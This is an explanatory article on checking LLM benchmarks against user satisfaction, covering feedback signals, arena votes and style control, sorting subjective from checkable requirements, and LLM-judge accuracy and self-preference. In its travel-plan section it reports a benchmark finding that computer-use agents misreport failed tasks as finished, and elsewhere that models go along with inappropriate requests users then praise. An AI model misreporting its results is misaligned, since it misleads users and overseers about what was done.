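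Rephrasing is just as ambiguous. Someone who asks for a beginner's guide to sourdough and then for a beginner's guide to rye sourdough may have found the first answer useless, or may have enjoyed it and become curious about rye. The two requests are worded almost identically in either case.

Hong and colleagues looked for repeated and rephrased requests partly by measuring this kind of similarity, and had an LLM check the matches. In 40,000 sessions, they counted 10,337 repeats and 4,773 rephrasings, compared with 65 thumbs-down ratings. Some of the users who repeated or rephrased a request were surely dissatisfied but didn't click thumbs-down, though nobody asked them, so it is hard to say how many.

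They also flagged users who seemed to have skimmed the answer, based on whether the next message came within 30 seconds and too soon for the answer's length. This would flag both someone who gave up on a rambling answer and someone who found the fact they needed in the first line and moved on.

Even the number of messages is hard to interpret. When Chen and colleagues inspected 20 low-rated coding sessions, they found users sending repeated messages to recover from errors. Elsewhere in the study, they interpret fewer messages as a sign that users had given up, and more messages as a sign of engagement. Each interpretation may be right for its own case, but a developer can't tell from the count alone which one applies.

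Praise can mislead too. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read some of these requests, they saw that users tended to praise models for going along with inappropriate ones. This part of the study used an LLM to detect feedback, and the LLM had found only 36% of the feedback in the hand-labelled conversations, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the examples show that a user can be pleased with an answer that a safety benchmark would rightly fail.

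#### Is the feedback too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints help a model improve its answers. They had a stronger LLM answer the original request twice, once from scratch and once with the user's complaint. In LMSYS, an automatic scorer that wasn't given the complaint preferred the second answer only 19% of the time. When the scorer was given the complaint, this rose to 48%. Their results were mixed overall, and they describe user feedback as noisy.

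Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the scorers instead. They inserted errors into good answers and had LLMs revise them with and without feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. But in 45% of the larger model's cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, an LLM judge failed to prefer that revision. Results on real conversations were in the same direction, although the test used there for whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators.

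When users and an LLM judge disagree, the judge may have missed a fault that the users noticed, so the disagreement doesn't show that the users were wrong.

Many complaints also concern one person's needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an LLM filter that classified only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations as feedback that would apply to everyone making the same request. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, but the original recipe may have been excellent for anyone else.

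#### Having a language model estimate satisfaction

A developer can also have an LLM read the conversation and estimate how satisfied the user was, instead of counting particular behaviours. Lin and colleagues were among the researchers working on this by 2024. Chen and colleagues tried it on coding sessions with three LLMs that are now outdated, and the estimates' correlations with users' star ratings were between 0.14 and 0.23. The LLMs underestimated users' satisfaction. In Hong and colleagues' study of ordinary chat, all 26 models erred in the other direction, missing many dissatisfied users. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies, so even for one model the same correction wouldn't work everywhere.

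These estimates are also a poor criterion for a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, because the two LLMs may share the same biases.

### Preference votes, length and formatting

Preference votes are easier to interpret than behaviour, but the ratings calculated from them don't show how good the answers were, even if voters can mark both answers as bad. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents train ten chat models, then invited people to compare the models' answers, using Arena's method. Voters marked both answers as bad in 129 of 1,291 accepted votes. The method counts such a vote as half a win for each model, just as it counts a tie between two excellent answers.

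The resulting ratings have no fixed zero point. Huang and colleagues set the average at 1,000, so if every model improved by the same amount, the ratings wouldn't change. The ratings can show that users prefer one model to another, but not that users are satisfied with the model they prefer.

Voters may also have less at stake than ordinary users. Visitors to this arena could draw a question from a bank instead of asking their own, and those who did had no need for the answer. Huang and colleagues discarded 394 of 1,685 votes after checks that included whether the voter had enough time to read both answers.

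Voters tend to choose longer answers. In the first round of voting, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the shorter one, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Arena adjusts for this with a method called style control, and has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. It extends the Bradley–Terry model by multiplying the odds that A beats B, *s*(A) / *s*(B), by a factor for the difference in style between the two answers:

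odds that A beats B = (*s*(A) / *s*(B)) × e^(*c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + *c*₃*d*₃ + *c*₄*d*₄).

The four differences, *d*, are in length, headers, list items and bold passages. Each is first calculated as the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. Arena measures length in tokens (words or parts of words), so answers of 600 and 200 tokens give (600 − 200) / (600 + 200) = 0.5. The program then rescales the differences so that 1 means one standard deviation across all the comparisons.

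The coefficients, *c*, measure how strongly each difference is associated with winning. Arena published a length coefficient of 0.249 in 2024. If two models are equally strong and their answers have the same formatting, but one answer is a standard deviation longer, the longer answer's odds of winning are e^0.249, or about 1.28 to 1, so it should win 56% of the time. The program estimates the strengths and coefficients together, so a model that wins mainly when its answers are longer gets a lower strength.

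In the first round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's chat model led the best agent-trained model by 21 points before style control. With style control, the two were nearly level, at 1,094 and 1,095. But the style coefficients were unstable between the first and second rounds. The coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, and the one for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. Each round had about a thousand usable votes or fewer, which is too few to separate the effects of features that usually occur together.

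Length can also help make an answer good. Between the two rounds, the agents received the votes on their models and trained the models further. The lowest-rated model's typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled gap to NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 points to 35. Since the ratings already adjusted for length, voters probably liked something else about the new answers, such as their completeness.

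#### Does style control make the ranking better?

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the models and other formatting. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced the figure to 11%. Varied vocabulary had a larger association with winning, at 17%.

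The adjustment changes some models' ranks dramatically. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The new order would seem more plausible to someone who already believed that GPT-5.3 was the better model, but that isn't independent evidence that the new order is more accurate.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with all seven, although none of the changes was statistically clear. The correlation with the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.72 to 0.70. That comparison didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether their large moves in the rankings were improvements.

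Style control may remove a bias, if bold text wins votes for weak answers, but it may also remove part of what makes better models better, if they organise their answers more clearly. Separating these effects would take an experiment that varies the formatting but not the content. Until then, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

Another reason to keep the unadjusted ranking when validating a benchmark against satisfaction is that users who find a well-organised answer easier to read are more satisfied with it. Adjusting for formatting removes some of that satisfaction from the ranking. The adjusted ranking is more useful for testing whether a benchmark tracks preferences that length and formatting don't explain.

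### Choosing an instrument for each claim

To show that intents with low benchmark scores also get low ratings from users, the best choice is to collect a star rating after each task and record what the user wanted. A survey that asks users to recall how satisfied they were with each intent is easier to run and good enough to rank the intents roughly. Either way, the developer should check that users with different intents respond at similar rates. If people rate failed coding tasks but don't rate disappointing jokes, coding will look worse than it is.

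To test whether the same models do well on the benchmark and with users, the developer should randomly assign models to conversations, without telling users which model they have, and collect star ratings. Random assignment prevents technical users from all ending up with the same model, which a survey of existing customers can't do. Preference votes are a good addition when two models are close, because each voter sees both answers, but the developer still needs star ratings to find out whether users find either model satisfactory.

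Testing the claim that *the same conversations succeed* requires users to rate each conversation in a random sample. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and complaints help find bad answers to repair, but they can't show how many bad answers the benchmark missed among users who gave no feedback. A follow-up a few days later would help with code or advice, because users may not discover a problem until they act on the answer.

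The claim that *the same user is better served* takes the most work to test, because each person has to rate several models several times. Ordinary product feedback rarely includes such repeated ratings. OpenHands assigned variants by conversation, so one user could try more than one, but only 12.75% of users rated more than one session. A developer would do better to recruit a smaller group and pay them to bring their own requests over several weeks, hiding the models' names and randomizing their order. Repeating some pairings would show how much of the difference between users comes from inconsistent ratings.

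## Separating subjective requests from those with a checkable answer

Before comparing ratings with benchmark scores, a developer should work out which parts of each request only the user can judge. A score and a rating might disagree about a travel plan because it includes a Monday visit to a museum that is closed that day, which the developer can check on the museum's website. If they disagree because the plan is too rushed for this user, the user is right. A correlation over unsorted requests mixes both kinds of disagreement, so it can't show whether the benchmark or the ratings need correcting.

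### A procedure for sorting requests

Developers can do a quick first sort of requests with an intent taxonomy, a list of purposes such as the six in URS. Users should choose the intent themselves when they submit a request, because they know what they wanted. The developer should also keep the request's original wording. *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (Bodonhelyi, Yang and Bozkir, 2024) compared answers to users' own prompts with answers to versions rewritten around the intent. Even when the intent was identified correctly, users tended to be more satisfied with the answers to their own prompts.

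A request's intent category is only a first guess at whether its answer can be checked. In one URS request that Wang and colleagues list under advice, a subjective intent, the user asks how long vegan blueberry croissants keep after baking from frozen. A baker could answer that without knowing the user's taste. Another request, listed under creative ideas, is for an explanation of photosynthesis for a nine-year-old, and any biology teacher can check the science. Text work counts as objective, but it includes a request for a Lunar New Year message to a boss, which has many good answers.

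Other taxonomies have the same problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) point out in *How People Use ChatGPT* that OpenAI's category "Practical Guidance" doesn't distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) classified 26.4% of the chatbot prompts it studied as personalized or subjective requests. The largest group of these was requests for expert insight, but many questions for experts have right answers.

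The developer therefore needs to test individual requests as well:

1. List what a good answer has to do, one requirement at a time, including needs that the user implied but didn't state.
2. For each requirement, ask whether two competent strangers with the same sources could settle it without the user's opinion. If they could, it is checkable.
3. If the strangers would only need a fact about the user, such as a budget or an allergy, get that fact and then check the requirement.
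4. Treat whatever is left as subjective, and ask the user to rate it.
5. Have two people do this separately, before they see any model's answers, and rewrite the requirements on which they disagree.

The timing in the last step matters because a developer who has already seen the scores may be tempted to reclassify a model's errors as matters of taste.

### A travel plan, part by part

Suppose a user writes: "Plan a relaxed Sunday and Monday in Porto for my mother and me. We like art and good food, and we want to spend less than €200, not counting the hotel."

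| Requirement | How to settle it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Each place is open when they arrive | Look up the opening hours | Checkable |
| The total is under €200 | Add up the prices for two people | Checkable |
| They can get from each stop to the next in time | Use a map and timetables | Checkable |
| The mother can manage the walking | Ask how far she can walk, then measure the route | Checkable after one question |
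| The pace is relaxed | Ask the user | Subjective |
| The art and restaurants suit them | Ask the user | Subjective |

Plan A meets all four checkable requirements but has nine stops, and the user rates its pace two out of five. Plan B has four stops and the user rates its pace five out of five, but it includes a museum on a day it is closed. If the user gives each plan a single overall rating before the trip, B will probably score higher. An LLM judge that looked up the opening hours might score A higher. A developer who trusted the user's overall rating might then adjust the judge until it no longer penalized plans for including closed museums.

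Separate results for each requirement let the developer check the judge's findings about opening hours against the published hours, and compare its assessment of the pace with the user's. The judge might be reliable about the hours but poor at predicting what the user finds relaxing.

Users can also be wrong about whether a task succeeded. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer for a user, found that failed tasks can seem finished because the agent misreports the outcome. In one group of failures, satisfaction was higher when the agent misreported.

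Rating aspects separately doesn't separate subjective requirements from checkable ones if a single aspect includes both. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), people who had used an assistant for planning tasks such as travel rated the help from 0 to 2 on three aspects. They gave full marks for practical utility 59% of the time, compared with 68% for detail and 69% for diversity. The study concludes that users were stricter about what would work in practice. But the plans may have been less practical than they were detailed. A plan could lose marks for practical utility because a museum was closed or because the user found it unappealing, so the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

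Even a maths problem can have a subjective part, because users differ in how they want to be helped. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 assistants with simulated users. In 43.8% of the 4,594 scored conversations where the assistant passed the task, it did not fully meet at least one of the user's needs. Simulated students who wanted a demonstration first got their preferred kind of help more often (average score 86.6) than those who wanted a hint first (75.3). The gap was just as large when the assistants reached the correct conclusion in every conversation. An assistant that solved the whole problem for a student who had asked for a hint would have received full marks if graded only against an answer key.

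The 43.8% may not hold for real users. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, about 83% or more of conversations with simulated users got full marks for practical utility, compared with 59% of those with people. Simulated users can still help a developer find unmet needs, but only real users can show how common those needs are.

### The 2024 survey of 411 users

The division of intents into objective and subjective comes partly from a survey that some of the URS researchers published in January 2024, shortly before the URS study. In *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) adapted a taxonomy of requests to Microsoft's Bing Chat. After three annotators tried it on 50 ChatGPT conversations, the group added categories for advice, creative ideas and use through a programming interface (API).

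The survey got 297 responses in Chinese and 114 in English, largely through the social media contacts of graduate students and professors. The results therefore describe an unusually educated group, and the models they used are now obsolete.

#### How the intents clustered

The researchers used a chi-square test on each pair of intents to see whether using LLMs for one was independent of using them for the other. They linked pairs with *p* < 0.05. The links formed three clusters, which they called objective use through a chat window, subjective use through a chat window, and use through an API. The subjective cluster contained advice, creative ideas and leisure.

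This evidence shows that the same people tend to use certain intents, but the test did not include information about whether the answers could be checked. Seven intents make 21 pairs, so we would expect about one link by chance even if none of the intents were related. The clusters are a reasonable starting point for sorting requests, but the labels "objective" and "subjective" are the researchers' interpretation.

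#### What users wanted

Respondents also voted for the tools they thought would improve answers for each intent. Personalization, defined as recommending content based on the user's interests, got a majority for all three subjective intents and for none of the others.

| Intent | Wanted personalization | Wanted web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 56% | 49% |
| Leisure | 56% | 50% |
| Creative ideas | 55% | 47% |
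| Factual information | 37% | 67% |
| Text work | 33% | 41% |
| Professional problems | 22% | 39% |

About half also wanted web browsing for the subjective intents, presumably because advice and recommendations depend on current facts. More than a third wanted personalization for factual information. Both results suggest that many requests, like the Porto plan, have both subjective and checkable parts.

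When respondents had to choose between detailed and concise answers, fewer than 40% chose detailed ones for leisure. An LLM judge that rewards detail would therefore tend to give lower scores to brief film recommendations, even though most of these users preferred concise answers. Respondents also had to choose between answers based on facts and answers based on "creations". Fewer than 40% chose facts for advice, creative ideas or leisure, but the same was true of text work, which is in the objective cluster.

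#### Satisfaction by intent

Users were most satisfied with text work, with more than 80% satisfied or very satisfied in both languages. Dissatisfaction was highest for creative ideas, at about 9% of Chinese respondents and 18% of English respondents who had used LLMs for that purpose. These groups were small. About 40% of respondents had used LLMs for creative ideas, so the 18% represents roughly eight people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 31%.

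For the other intents, satisfaction doesn't clearly follow the split between objective and subjective requests. Only about 58% of Chinese respondents were satisfied with help on professional problems, an objective intent. Among the chat uses in the Chinese survey, the most and least common had higher average ratings than those in between, and the least common was leisure, a subjective intent.

### Are users less satisfied with subjective uses?

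In the URS ratings, users were less satisfied with the subjective intents. Data from ChatGPT itself shows a different pattern.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied a large sample of consumer conversations in a project with OpenAI. They had an LLM infer users' satisfaction from their next message, rather than asking them, and label each interaction good, bad or unknown. According to Solveo's summary of the paper, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, the overall ratio of good to bad interactions rose from about 3 in late 2024 to more than 4 in July 2025. By topic, the ratio was above 7 for self-expression (about 88% good, excluding unknowns), 2.7 for technical help (73%) and 1.7 for multimedia (63%).

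Self-expression, which includes personal reflection, is highly subjective, and it did best. Technical help did much worse, although users can often check it by running the code. But the order isn't simply the reverse of the URS order, because multimedia includes image generation, which depends heavily on taste.

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages into Asking (for information or advice), Doing (having ChatGPT produce something) and Expressing. National Review quotes their finding that Asking got higher ratings than Doing from both the classifier and users' direct feedback. This supports the classifier to some extent, but it doesn't settle the question about subjective uses, because Asking includes both questions with a checkable answer, such as "When did the Berlin Wall fall?", and subjective ones, such as "Should I leave my job?"

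The labels are doubtful. A critique of the paper's methods by the Thoughtful Technologist, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, notes that the researchers validated their classifiers on only 149 conversations. People who judged the quality of those interactions had an agreement score of only 0.13, little better than chance. Random labelling errors would usually make topics look more alike, so they probably don't explain a gap as wide as 7 to 1.7. The gap more likely reflects a real difference in what users write next, which may or may not be a difference in satisfaction.

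For example, suppose coding help and personal reflection each satisfy 80% of users, and 10% of satisfied users say so in their next message. If 10% of dissatisfied users complain about personal reflection, it gets 8 positive messages for every 2 negative ones, a ratio of 4. Coders often find a mistake within seconds and paste the error message into the chat. If 25% of dissatisfied coders do so, coding gets 8 positive messages for every 5 negative ones, a ratio of 1.6, even though satisfaction is the same.

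More recent data doesn't resolve this. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) tracks what people used ChatGPT for through September 2026, but not how satisfied they were. Wang, Guo and colleagues had 115 people use an assistant to plan recipes, gifts and trips and to learn skills, following their own preferences. Participants were satisfied with 84% of the 8,060 replies they rated. Most of these tasks would count as advice, so users can be satisfied with answers to subjective requests. But the study had no factual questions for comparison, and its participants were paid to complete set tasks.

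The evidence that users were less satisfied with creative ideas in early 2024 is fairly good, since both surveys suggest it. It doesn't support a general rule that subjective requests leave users less satisfied, and the 2024 pattern may no longer hold.

### Why one intent gets lower ratings than another

When an intent does get lower ratings, the obvious explanation is that the model's answers are worse; for example, models may be better at explaining tax rules than at writing jokes. To test this, a developer could show users the model's answer and one by a skilled person, such as an accountant or a comedian, without saying which is which. If users rate the comedian's jokes far above the model's but see little difference between the accountant's explanation and the model's, the model's jokes are the problem. If they give the comedian's jokes low ratings too, something else is lowering the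 ratings.

Users might have higher or vaguer expectations for some intents than for others. Someone who wants the boiling point of ethanol knows what a good answer looks like, while someone who wants "something fun to do on Saturday" may only find out by rejecting suggestions. Before showing the answer, the developer could ask users how good they expect it to be and what would earn five stars. A stronger test would be to tell a randomly chosen group of users that the suggestions are a first draft. If they rate the same answers higher than other users do, expectations affect ratings.

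People who use LLMs for one purpose may be harder to please in general than people who use them for another. Suppose 60 lenient users rate every answer 4.5 and 40 strict users rate every answer 3.5. All 100 ask factual questions, and the answers get an average rating of 4.1. All the strict users but only 10 of the lenient ones also ask for creative ideas, which get an average rating of 3.7. The average ratings differ by 0.4 even though no user rates creative ideas lower than factual answers.

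Different groups use LLMs for different things. In URS, professional problems made up 42% of the Chinese requests but 18% of the English ones. In the 2024 survey, Chinese respondents were also more satisfied than English ones with most intents. If one group rates more generously than another, the intents it prefers will look better than they should. Comparing ratings of two intents by the same people would correct for this. Respondents to the 2024 survey were asked to rate every intent they had used, so its data would allow this comparison.

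The model may also have lacked information about the user that would have improved its answer. For example, a capable model can still recommend a steakhouse to a vegetarian who didn't mention being one. In *PersonaCUABench*, satisfaction averaged 4.04 out of 5 for the original requests and between 3.10 and 3.59 for groups of personas (descriptions of particular kinds of user). This fits the explanation, but a persona can also make a task harder by adding requirements, so missing information may not explain the whole drop.

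*PersonaCUABench* tests two remedies that a developer could also try: showing the model the user's profile, and making it ask a clarifying question before it starts. The developer should add the profile to a random subset of conversations. If the profile raises ratings for advice but not for factual questions, missing context explains part of the difference between the two kinds of request. The profile is the cleaner test because a clarifying question also takes up the user's time, which may lower the rating.

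One study could test all these explanations if each participant submitted both factual questions and requests for advice over several weeks. The developer would record participants' expectations in advance, give the model a profile of the user in a random half of the conversations, and include some answers written by skilled people. Asking every participant to rate a few of the same answers would also show who rates strictly. Several of the explanations may be true at once, and each calls for a different response. Training a better model won't help much if the low ratings come from strict users, and asking clarifying questions won't help if the model is bad at writing jokes.

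## Scoring open-ended answers automatically

After a developer sorts the requests, some requirements remain that only the user can judge, such as whether a travel plan feels relaxed. Asking users to rate every answer soon becomes impractical, because comparing ten models on 1,000 requests takes 10,000 ratings, and each new version of a model takes another 1,000. An LLM judge can score the same answers far more cheaply, but its score for a subjective requirement is a prediction of what users would think, and the developer has to find out how often that prediction is right.

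### Choices in building a judge

A judge can score one answer at a time or pick the better of two. Single scores are easier to compare with satisfaction ratings, but they often tie. In a test on 30 pairs of answers, Hong and colleagues found that answers scored separately from 1 to 4 tied in 60% of the pairs. Pairwise judging separates close answers better, but, like a preference vote, it doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good.

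The order of the two answers can also change an LLM judge's verdict. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had an LLM compare 30 pairs of creative texts, then compare them again in reverse order. The judge's verdict on creative quality stayed the same for 83.3% of the pairs, and its verdict on following instructions for 76.7%. Developers should run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

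Another choice is whether to give the judge a reference answer. This works well when the answer is a matter of fact. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that had the official answers to legal questions agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In 10.8% of cases, it failed an answer that people accepted, often because the answer was accurate but less specific than the judge required. It passed an answer that people rejected in only 0.9% of cases. This strictness does more harm on subjective requests, where a good answer may share nothing with the reference, as with the lists of TV series in URS. For those requests, a developer could give the judge several very different references, or none.

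The scoring criteria need to suit what the answer is meant to do. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the sentences using ready-made criteria from Amazon, and people rated 60 of them. When an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this sentence 4.89 out of 5 on average, but Claude gave it 2 for faithfulness because the sentence added something the interviewer hadn't explicitly said.

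The criterion behind that objection was wrong for this task, because the researchers had asked for what the speaker was trying to express. The objection would be sensible for a summary of a contract. Another criterion, coherence, was too easy to be useful, since 59 of the 60 sentences got full marks for it.

Criteria written for each request avoid this problem, but the judge may apply them more strictly than people do. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts assessed each of 100 samples of research plans. When the experts found that a plan failed an item on its list of criteria, LLM judges agreed 89–98% of the time, but the judges also marked items as failed that the experts had passed. The judges also differed in how often they agreed with the majority of experts about which plan was better, with GPT-5-Thinking agreeing in 75.3% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet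 in only 50.0%.

#### Learning how much each criterion matters

Two judges can agree on every criterion and still disagree about which answer is better, because they weight the criteria differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. They excluded two judges that were too sensitive to the order of the answers. When two of the remaining 19 judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, all 19 found one of two home workout plans more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found the other more insightful, but the 19 split 8 to 11 over which plan was better.

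The researchers modelled the probability that a judge prefers answer A as

*P*(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …)).

Each *d* records which answer has more of an attribute, each *w* is the weight of that attribute, and *b* is a constant. Suppose *d* is 1 when A has more and −1 when B has more, and *b* is 0. If A is more insightful and B is more specific, a judge with weights of 0.5 for insight and 0.8 for specificity prefers A with a probability of 43%. Swapping the weights raises this to 57%, even though the judge still rates A as more insightful and B as more specific.

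A developer can therefore keep the judge's attribute comparisons and learn the weights from users' choices. Cao and colleagues learned weights from 17 existing datasets, whose labels came from people, AI models or benchmark criteria. Average agreement with labels the method hadn't seen rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Excluding one dataset, whose labels were easy to predict from differences in style, reduced the gain from 5.5 points to 4.

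With 256 labels per dataset, this method beat fine-tuning (training the judge itself further) for all four models tested. With all the training labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four. A developer with a few hundred ratings should probably start by learning weights.

### Predicting users' thumbs in UXBench

Hong and colleagues had many more ratings to work with. Their benchmark, UXBench, uses conversations from Yuanbao, a chat assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, whose users had agreed to share their logs. On the project page, Hong and colleagues report starting with 38,331 disliked and 33,253 liked conversations. At the rate in their sample, 65 thumbs-down in 40,000 sessions, collecting that many dislikes would take about 24 million sessions. Filtering the conversations left 7,400 test cases.

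In the main test of judges, an LLM reads a conversation and predicts whether the user liked or disliked the answer. Users liked the answer in half of the 2,000 cases and disliked it in the other half, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows results for four of the 26 prompted models and for a judge that the researchers trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

| Judge | Liked answers recognized | Disliked answers recognized | Overall accuracy |
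|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 61.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 65.1% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 49.3% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% | 55.6% |
| Trained on thumbs | 82.1% | 72.4% | 77.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate prompted model. DeepSeek V3 predicted a thumbs-up for almost every answer. All 26 models were better at recognizing liked answers than disliked ones, which Hong and colleagues call a positive bias.

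The bias may arise because judges mainly check for mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 classified the likely reasons for the 1,000 dislikes and attributed only 11.0% to factual errors, compared with 34.3% to excessive length or repetition and 24.8% to incomplete answers. The users hadn't given their reasons, so these shares are an LLM's interpretation, though people checked the categories.

Positive bias makes models look more alike. If a judge recognizes a share *g* of liked answers and a share *h* of disliked ones, then

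share of answers the judge passes = (1 − *h*) + (*g* + *h* − 1) × share that users like.

With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, *g* + *h* − 1 is 0.506, so a 10-point difference in the share of answers users like becomes about 5 points in the judge's scores. With DeepSeek V3 as the judge, it shrinks to about 1 point, which is easy to miss. The order of the models stays the same as long as the judge has the same error rates for each model.

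The balanced test also makes judges look more useful for finding bad answers than they would be in practice. Suppose users dislike 50 out of 1,000 answers. At the accuracy in the table, Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 31 of those 50, along with 104 that users liked. Users would have disliked fewer than a quarter of the flagged answers.

#### What made the predictions better

Finer scales and lists of criteria didn't help. With scales from 1–4 up to 1–7, three of the best judges recognized between 42.6% and 59.4% of disliked answers. With criteria from other benchmarks, they recognized between 20.0% and 42.4%. These figures depend partly on the cutoff that converts a rating into a thumbs up or thumbs down. A scale could rank answers well and still miss many disliked ones if the cutoff is too lenient.

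Asking the judge to think about the user worked better. One prompt had the judge first infer the user's expertise, goal, mood and expectations from the conversation, then predict whether the user gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. This added 4.54 points on average across five models, improving four and leaving the fifth no worse. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step gave small or inconsistent gains.

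The result makes sense if a thumbs-up or thumbs-down depends on who gives it, and Wang, Guo and colleagues also got better predictions from judges that knew how the user had rated earlier conversations. But UXBench's chart of these gains shows accuracy on disliked answers, so part of the improvement could come from the judges becoming stricter.

The trained judge learned from 17,106 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings given in May 2026, and the test cases came from January to March. Its overall 1.9-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. It clearly recognized more disliked answers than Opus did, but it also recognized fewer liked ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that models can learn to judge user experience.

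A standard calculation from psychology separates how strict a judge is from how well it tells answers apart. It assumes that the judge places every answer on an internal scale and passes those above a threshold. If the liked and disliked answers each form a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is

*d*′ = *z*(*g*) + *z*(*h*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. This gives 1.23 + 0.29 = 1.52 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.92 + 0.59 = 1.51 for the trained judge. By this measure, they separate liked from disliked answers equally well, and the trained judge wins because its threshold is in a better place. A stricter threshold would raise Claude Opus 4.7 to about 78%. A developer could try this without any training, by asking the judge for the probability of a thumbs-down and using a few hundred real thumbs to choose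 the cutoff. The trained judge may still be cheaper to run, since it is fairly small.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for health advice in three Indian languages. Training three models on human ratings made their scores spread more than three times as widely, but their average correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

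#### How much a stranger can predict

Three people with customer service experience also tried to predict the thumbs ratings on 50 cases each, and got 68%, 74% and 66% right. The best LLM judges are therefore about as accurate as an experienced stranger. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because only the user knows what was wrong.

The people recognized 72–76% of disliked answers but only about 65% of liked ones, the opposite of the LLMs' error.

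An LLM judge is probably less accurate on ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than on the benchmark. An LLM filter scored the benchmark's cases for qualities such as credibility and representativeness and removed those that scored poorly. It probably removed many ratings that made no sense to an LLM, which are the ones an LLM judge would be most likely to get wrong.

### Ranking models by predicted satisfaction

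Hong and colleagues also used the trained judge to rank models. They took 4,900 requests for which the user had disliked Yuanbao's answer, had the 26 models write new answers, and recorded the percentage of each model's answers that the judge predicted users would like. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 57.1% and GPT-5 mini last with 24.0%.

In a harder test, the models replied to 500 users who had complained. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, satisfied the judge only 12.8% of the time. Across all models, 46% of replies relied mainly on an apology, and fewer than 4% went straight to fixing the problem.

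Newer models tended to do better on the 4,900 requests. Among 16 models, the rank correlation between release date and predicted satisfaction was 0.52. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.85, so the true relationship could be anywhere from almost absent to very strong. Without the lightweight models, the correlation was 0.48 and no longer statistically significant.

No users rated these new answers. The ranking comes from a judge that mispredicted 23% of thumbs ratings, even on answers from the assistant it had learned from. It may do worse with models that write differently. For example, if Yuanbao's long answers tend to be repetitive, the judge may have learned to penalize length, and would then underrate a model whose long answers are useful.

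In a small human check, five experts compared pairs of answers to 30 queries, and 83.3% of the time they preferred the answer that the judge had rated good. This is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen pairs in which the judge rated one answer good and the other bad, so the check provides little evidence about close cases. The experts also weren't the users who had made the requests.

In another comparison, the experts preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro to ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro 63.0% of the time, in line with the judge's scores of 57.1% and 48.7%. Thirty queries are too few to settle finer differences, such as the half-point between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 in second place. That would require thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users randomly assigned to the models.

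### Judges that favour their own family

Hong and colleagues also tried prompted models as judges of the new answers, and the ranking changed considerably. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-5.2 came first, with 78.3% of its answers judged good, and two other GPT models came next. The judge trained on thumbs ratings had given GPT-5.2 only 30.8%, the second-lowest score of all 26 models.

The best evidence of bias comes from two judges that compared the same two models. In 500 cases, GPT-5.2 chose GPT-5.1's answer over Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own answer 83.8% of the time, so the two judges can't both be good predictors of what users prefer.

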